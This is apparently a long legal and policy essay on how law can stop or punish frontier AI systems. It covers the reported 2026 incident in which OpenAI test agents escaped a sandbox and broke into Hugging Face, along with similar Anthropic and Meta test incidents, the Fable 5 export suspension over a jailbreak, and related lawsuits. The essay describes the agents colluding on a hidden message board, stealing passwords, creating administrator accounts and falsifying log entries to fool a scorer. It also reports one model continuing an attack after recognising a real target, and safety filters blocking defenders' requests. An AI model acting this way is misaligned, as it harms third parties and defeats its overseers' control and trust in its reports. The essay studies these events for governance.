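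Zhong's main example is less convincing. In a 2026 case in Shanghai, the defendants rewrote a chatbot's instructions to get around its safety limits and sold access to the pornographic text it produced. Zhong presents this as a system acting on its own, but the defendants plainly intended the result. The Hugging Face break-in fits the premise better, since it was not obvious at first whose system was responsible. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

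Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by changing what prosecutors have to prove, as Slabe proposes. Zhong wants clear rules on when courts may presume fault and how they should decide what caused a harm. These rules would come after official guidance on companies' duties and exemptions from liability, and after monitoring that blocks dangerous requests and accounts in real time. The second premise is therefore a good argument against relying on ordinary crimes, but a weaker one against offences designed for AI.

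Even under Slabe's offence, prosecutors would have to prove that a particular company's system caused the harm. This may be easy when there is a single agent with good logs, as in the Larkfield case, but it would be harder if several companies' agents had worked together or deleted their records. An inspector who finds that a company cannot stop its agent does not have to prove that the agent caused any harm.

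### Fear of disclosure

The third premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Much of what the public knows about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers in 2026 comes from the developers. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its tests and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. Slabe cites the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new American state laws on AI arguably did not require anyone to report even the Hugging Face incident. If they are right, a company that feared prosecution might lawfully have stayed silent.

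OpenAI published its findings under legal pressure. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general had already announced the state's criminal investigation in April. On August 24, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection laws, and two days later the company released its account of what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. But that break-in was already public, so OpenAI could not have hidden it. Anthropic's disclosures are a better test because nobody else had found the intrusions and no criminal offence clearly applied when the company disclosed them. Its lawyers might have advised against disclosure if Slabe's proposed offence had been in force.

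Legislators could reduce the problem by making reports compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits. Legislators could also pay employees who report violations, which Shavell considers promising because people inside an organisation often know about its offences but need a substantial reward to come forward. They could do either without first deciding whether to create a crime. A failure-to-prevent offence would encourage companies to keep good records, but not to publish them after an accident.

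### What an inspector can check

According to Shavell, safety rules work best when officials can easily tell whether a precaution is worthwhile and whether a company has taken it. A fire inspector can see whether a hotel has sprinklers. It is much harder to decide how much wood the hotel may store in its basement, or to check every day that it has not stored more. Legislators therefore tend to require sprinklers but leave wood storage to the law of damages.

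The duty to be able to stop a machine is an old example of such a rule. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control the train's speed. A regulator could similarly ask an AI company to halt a running agent, time how long it takes, and check that the agent's passwords no longer work. If the duty covered only the five to fifteen companies that the European Commission's drafters had in mind, these inspections would cost little compared with the risks.

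Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write good rules for frontier AI. Companies understand their models better than any agency does, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. He adds that companies facing liability would probably take the clearly worthwhile precautions anyway. Shavell's theory supports Weil's doubt about regulators, because it favours penalties for harm where the authorities know little about a risk. But the company in the example would not buy the $200 million precaution, even though it is clearly worthwhile. For catastrophic risks, a few simple rules can therefore be useful even if the regulator knows much less than the company.

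A more serious difficulty is that a capable agent may keep running elsewhere or work around the stop. A company that can stop an agent under test conditions may still be unable to stop one that has obtained a password to another company's servers. Inspectors could therefore catch a company with no working stop, but they could not guarantee that a stop would work in an emergency.

### A crime that does not wait for harm

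Whether the law acts before or after harm is a separate choice from whether it uses regulation or criminal law, although the dispute often sounds like a choice between regulation before harm and crimes after it. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention, and who intervenes. Criminal law can apply before harm as well as after it, as it does with offences of attempt and endangerment.

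| | Administrative or civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | A regulator fines a company that cannot stop its system | A court convicts a company that wilfully runs a system it cannot stop |
| After harm | A court awards damages, including Weil's punitive damages | A court convicts a company under Slabe's offence |

The first, second and fourth premises favour acting before harm occurs. None of them shows that the rules must be administrative, although fear of disclosure could be a reason not to create criminal offences, whether they apply before or after harm.

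There is also an argument for a criminal penalty before harm, because a rich company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Yeh notes that fines under the EU's AI Act for makers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppose the company in the example has a turnover of $20 billion, and inspectors catch a missing precaution one year in four. The largest possible fine is $600 million, which averages $150 million a year. Skipping the precaution saves $200 million a year, so the company would gain financially by breaking the rule.

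A legislature could raise the maximum fine, pay for more inspections, or let the regulator order the company to stop running the system. It could also back the duty with a criminal offence. Shavell observes that legislatures tend to do this when fines alone cannot enforce a safety rule. The American money-laundering offence to which TD Bank pleaded guilty works in a similar way.

Making it an offence to run a powerful AI system without the ability to stop it would combine the two views. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the system had caused harm or explain why it had behaved as it did. Managers who skipped the $200 million precaution would risk conviction every year, not only in the one year in a thousand when disaster struck. The offence would give supporters of new crimes the public condemnation they want, while giving supporters of the control-first view a duty that inspectors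 could check in advance.

Such an offence could make the disclosure problem worse, because a company that found a fault in its stop and reported it might be confessing to a crime. The legislature could reduce this risk by protecting companies that promptly report a fault and suspend the system until they repair it. It could also limit the offence to companies that knew their stop did not work, or deliberately avoided finding out.

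Lawmakers would still have to define a working stop capability by specifying which parts of the system must halt, how fast, and what tests the capability must pass. A court could not fairly convict anyone without that standard. Perez found binding requirements on stopping in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, and none of them were complete. Regulators and engineers would therefore have to do much of the control-first work before the offence could take effect. Alternatively, the legislature could let a regulator inspect each system and order specific repairs, and criminalise only continuing to run the system in defiance of that order.

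## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it can hack computers. Staff give agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, switch off the filters that normally block such work, and run the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without open internet access. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had looked into the agents' behaviour twice in the preceding two weeks, and the tests continued both times, the second time after a two-day pause.

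Most of the public record comes from two reports dated August 26. OpenAI wrote one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research after six days in OpenAI's offices. They took no fee, but OpenAI set the dates they examined and could remove confidential material, and the agreed questions did not cover its safeguards or its response. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI itself.

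OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had been stuck on impossible exercises; OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out the expected answers within hours but assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about that check, though they recognised that this was outside their task. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

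### Five alarms

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff linked this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, which had crashed | They took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
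| About July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems | It cut off the intruder's access and rebuilt the affected machines |
| July 19 | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | Staff stopped the ExploitGym tests and, on July 20, connected their agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and it didn't need anyone's permission to close its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. By then it had also told law enforcement.

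Hugging Face cut the agents off only from its own machines. OpenAI hosted the agents, and on July 19 agents in further tests gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face's action may not have been the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs ended together around the start of July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply before the company cut them off.

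Hugging Face also had trouble working out what had happened. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked their requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own computers.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the company's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Until then, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI had not connected its agents' misbehavior to the attack.

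### Why the tests continued

OpenAI had the means to stop the agents and needed nobody's permission. On July 20, once OpenAI understood the problem, its staff blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

OpenAI took longer to stop everything. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down another version from the same family. An inspector timing the stop could have recorded a few hours or nine days, depending on what had to stop.

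The decisions in June and early July were the more serious failure. On June 27, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, and OpenAI says its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The company now plans to specify who may pause or end a test. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would probably have required staff to pause the test on June 27, because they already knew the alarm was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

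OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was assessing its own system with hindsight. People who received earlier alerts had let the tests continue, so a faster alert alone might have changed little.

Evidence from the agents' logs could also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its scorers or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts the investigators received.

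### Whether OpenAI had to report it

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21. Probably no American state law required it to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published three days after the disclosure.

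Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

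Arnold and Llerena considered each part of the fourth category. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might only have used any available means to solve their exercises, and nobody outside the company then knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. The test was designed to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest part to establish, because the incident had injured nobody and caused limited financial harm. They concluded that the duty to report arguably did not apply.

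The August reports somewhat strengthen the case for a duty. The falsified logs are evidence of deception, although a lawyer could argue that fooling a scorer is different from evading the developer's monitoring. OpenAI also called the incident "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which would help anyone trying to show an increased risk. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's rules.

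A compulsory report would have revealed little anyway. Arnold and Llerena say these laws ask for little more than a date and a brief summary, which is less than OpenAI published voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is harmed. They would also include models that a company uses only internally, and let officials investigate.

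The deadline for reporting would matter too. An earlier version of SB 53 gave companies 15 days to report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Had that deadline applied to the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5, the company could have waited until July 20, a week after the attack ended. Officials would have needed a report within two days to question the decision to resume testing.

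Voluntary disclosure also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, from May 2026, that later came to light. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thinks stricter rules might also help the company by hindering its competitors. Scott Wiener, the Californian legislator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that earlier bill, and the governor vetoed it.

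### Responses that needed no prosecution

OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for security defenders. Other developers checked their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure. The company found suspicious runs that day and stopped all its hacking tests.

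In six runs, beginning in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The models therefore mistook real computers for part of the exercise, at least at first. Nobody was checking the logs closely enough to stop them, although Anthropic could have done so at any time.

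Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three involved, stopped on its own when it identified the target as real. Anthropic cautions that three cases without experimental controls cannot show that newer models behave better.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter questioning Meta's safeguards. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Shepparton News. Two of the three developers had therefore relied on the same outside company to contain their agents.

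State officials first acted on August 3, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts sent a letter asking OpenAI to preserve its records and to "cease and desist" from this kind of hacking test until it showed that it could run such tests safely. The letter was a request rather than a stop order, and OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym two weeks earlier.

Alabama's subpoena of August 24 legally required OpenAI to provide information but did not order it to stop anything. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, covering OpenAI's safety measures, the losses caused by the break-in, and any similar incidents. One request is for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Three weeks earlier, Alabama had joined the other states in demanding protection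 for whistleblowers. OpenAI had announced its report in July, before the subpoena, but the subpoena could give officials access to records that OpenAI left out.

### What a prosecutor or regulator could have done

A federal prosecutor would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. It usually requires intentional access to a computer without permission, but OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a provision on recklessly causing damage. They think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a capable hacking system with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world.

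However, that provision still requires the access to be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-replicating program spread through other people's computers without further direction. But he had released it deliberately. No court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

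OpenAI's report would help prosecutors prove recklessness, because it shows that staff knew by July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. It would also help the defence, because staff rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about before resuming.

British prosecutors might face a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the incident raises the question of whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Slabe's proposed offence would remove the need to prove intent, but only if the harm exceeded its threshold.

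No American regulator had clear authority to halt an internal test, which is one reason for the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In June, the federal government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw models from the public, as Lawfare notes, but OpenAI had never released the main model in this attack. A state attorney general would generally have needed a court injunction. To act in time, any of these officials would have had to know about the warnings inside OpenAI.

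The case supports the control-first view, but not a rule that only requires companies to be able to stop their systems. OpenAI would probably have passed a simple test of whether it could halt ExploitGym. A regulator would also have needed to require OpenAI to pause the tests when agents crossed a security boundary, report the incident promptly, and explain it before resuming. Applied on July 5, such a rule would have given officials six days to examine the problem before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

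A new offence could have strengthened that rule by making managers more cautious about restarting the tests. It would have been less useful on its own, because the people in charge had not understood what the agents' messages meant. For the same reason, a regulator would need staff who could examine the agents' logs rather than rely on the company's explanation.

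## Stops under general law: the Fable and Mythos suspension and the San Francisco lawsuit

Congress has not given anyone a dedicated power to halt a frontier model, so during 2026 the federal government, several states and a group of nonprofits tried to use laws written for other purposes. The federal government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. The states and the nonprofits went to court, which has been much slower.

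### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards because it is for general use. These safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that could help a hacker. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems.

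At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American users could in principle have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

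Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would have made the suspension narrower but less protective, since an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Most of the government's public case came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber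 weapon operable.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

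If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost little from the withdrawal because they could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

The repair partly supports the government's side. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so Sacks's demand for a repair was feasible. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

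On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because Anthropic knew exactly who its users were.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Other developers could hardly tell from this what they would have to do to avoid a suspension. When it announced the models' return, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but a government that can suspend a company's main product is in a strong position to ask for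 such promises, even if no law requires them.

### Whether export law covers a chatbot

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover information as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can, without public consultation, send a single company an "is informed" letter that requires it to obtain a licence from then on. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

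How far the law supports the directive depends on what exactly the department was controlling.

| What the department might control | Who would lose access | The legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model | Anthropic's foreign staff, other than permanent residents | Ordinary customers never receive the weights, so the control would not affect them |
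| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreigners who ask for that help | It does not obviously justify blocking harmless answers too |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet |

A control on the weights fits the regulations best, but it could have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the flaw. Anthropic's description of the directive matches the last row, which has the weakest legal basis. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered such access. Rozenshtein argues that without such a law, the department would have to justify the total ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's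 filters could not reliably block dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

No court decided the question, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. Wilful violations of export controls are a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The directive was therefore an administrative order backed by a criminal penalty, and it worked without a prosecution.

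The stop was still limited. The government was worried about people misusing a model, not about a model acting against its developer's wishes. A ban on foreign access would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's American staff could have kept running the tests.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach, signing an executive order that directed officials to design a voluntary scheme. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a disclaimer that nothing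 in the section on this scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The June 12 directive did not breach the disclaimer, which applies only to its own section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The directive, issued within two weeks of the order, showed that the order did not guarantee developers could release models without permission.

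The voluntary scheme also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

Cooperation may also be less voluntary than it looks. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The government needs no legal basis to make a request, and the company has no decision to appeal. TechTarget questions whether review under the order will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts. Any developer thinking of refusing also has to consider the suspension of Fable 5.

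The order is firmest about crime, as Perez observed. It directs prosecutors to use existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The instruction targets people who use AI to break into computers, so it fits poorly when AI agents break into a company that nobody told them to attack. Imprisoning one hacker for using Fable 5 also wouldn't stop another from opening an account.

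### What the nonprofits want a judge to do

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would go much further than the June directive, which covered only two models and left Anthropic free to train more.

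The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- building AI that improves itself in repeated rounds
- trying to create superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across the board
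- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer may become unable to control

Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted this kind of loss, as long as the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and did not spend the resources on the lawsuit. The nonprofits may therefore meet the requirement, though they will have to prove what they spent and why.

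It will be harder to show that the companies broke the law. An "unlawful" practice must violate some other rule, and the nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. In California, this means a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, for example by endangering their health or obstructing their use of property. The hacking incidents are evidence of interference with property, but so far they have affected few organisations. The nonprofits could also argue that a practice is unfair even if no other law forbids it, although Californian courts have not settled on a single test of unfairness in such cases.

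To show a risk of catastrophic harm, the nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. His estimate is useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, and they would find it awkward to call the fear absurd. But Amodei was estimating how the whole future of AI might turn out, and a judge would need evidence about what these defendants are doing now and how likely it is to cause the harm.

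The judge would also have to write an order that the companies could follow. A ban on "new models" might cover a model that translates menus, and the parties would soon argue about whether a safety update counts as a new model. If the nonprofits asked for an order before trial, the judge would weigh their chance of winning against the harm to each side in the meantime. A freeze would cost the companies billions, so the nonprofits would need a strong case. The judge could more easily justify an order that bars the companies from running hacking agents unless an independent check has shown that the agents cannot reach the internet. The evidence for that danger is already strong, and an inspector could see whether the companies were complying.

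An order against these companies would leave developers in China and smaller American ones free to continue. But it would bind all five companies at once, so none of them would have to fear that the other four would overtake it. The companies would find this hard to arrange among themselves. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development.

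As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and there was no reported ruling.

### Florida's longer wait

In a similar but earlier case, Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General relied on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law, the rules developed by judges. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in federal court. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to cause delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

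On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida cited the Hugging Face break-in and several other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes Florida's argument that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI could have agreed to the injunction if it wanted to be restrained, but its spokesman said the rules should cover the whole industry, not just one company.

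The motion was still pending more than six weeks later, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. The motion may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI also had its own incidents to worry about. Because the pause is voluntary, OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough, whereas the injunction Florida requested would give someone independent a say.

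In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Among other things, they want a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed way to verify such alignment, so an order in those words might amount to an indefinite ban.

### Orders to delete a model

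The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used a general consumer law, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, to have models destroyed. In 2021, it settled a case alleging that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

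Deletion is more drastic than anything the government did to Fable 5, because a company that deletes a model has to train a new one, while Anthropic kept its models and put them back on sale. These cases therefore help the nonprofits answer the claim that a law against unfair business practices cannot be used against an AI model.

However, they are weak precedents for a freeze. All three companies settled, so the FTC did not have to persuade a judge at trial that the models should be deleted. The orders also dealt with models that had been built on wrongly obtained data or used in harmful ways, whereas the nonprofits want to block models that do not exist yet because of what they might do. The orders were slow, too. Everalbum settled about four years after it launched its facial recognition feature in 2017.

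### What would make a fast stop fair

The June directive is good evidence for the control-first view in one respect, because the government stopped two models without proving that anyone had committed a crime or even made a mistake. But criminal procedure protects the accused by requiring the legislature to define the offence in advance, the prosecutor to disclose evidence, and an independent court to decide. Anthropic had none of these protections, although the directive cost it more than many criminal fines would have.

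Acting quickly can be worth that drawback for a short time. Suppose withdrawing a model costs its users $50 million a day, and a newly reported jailbreak, if real, would let criminals cause $5 billion of damage. If officials think there is a 5% chance that it is real, the expected damage is $250 million, and a withdrawal that prevented it would be worth up to five days of lost use. A 19-day withdrawal, as long as the Fable suspension, would cost $950 million, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance were at least 19%.

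Officials can therefore reasonably stop a model on thin evidence if they use the first few days to test that evidence. In June, the most useful test was whether other models could do the same things. If an attacker can get the same help from Haiku 4.5, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no damage, even if the jailbreak is real. The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says they examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department should have asked them about the Amazon report before the suspension entered its second week.

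Officials might also use such a power to punish a company they dislike. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that one federal court found a parallel designation of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

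None of this proves that the directive was retaliation, since officials can have both a real security concern and a political grudge. But when they give no written reasons, outsiders cannot tell which motive led to the directive, and even a justified stop looks suspicious.

A few requirements would reduce this risk without much delay. The law could require officials to state their reasons in the order itself, since they must already have some evidence when they decide to act. If some of that evidence is secret, they could show that part to company staff with security clearance. The law could also require them to apply the same test to every model with similar abilities, which would make it harder to single out one developer.

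Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale of jailbreak severity, which could supply part of that test. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would probably score low on the first measure. The criteria are sensible, but the companies that would benefit from low scores should not assign them.

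A stop also needs an end date and independent review. One precedent is the Clean Air Act's sixty-day limit on emergency orders. For an AI model with many users, a week or two might be enough, after which the government would have to convince a judge that the danger remained. The judge could hear secret evidence in private, with the help of an expert who works for neither side.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. Bills to create a dedicated stop power are already before lawmakers in the United States and Britain.

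## Stop buttons, human overseers and withdrawal orders in the EU and Asia

The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China already have laws that let officials tell a company to suspend or withdraw some AI systems. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed. It has one set of rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or running a power grid, and another for the general-purpose models that many AI systems run on. National authorities enforce most of the first set, and the European Commission enforces the second.

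### Rules that start in 2027

The EU's rules on stop buttons and human overseers do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July EU lawmakers postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the amended law, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

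| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
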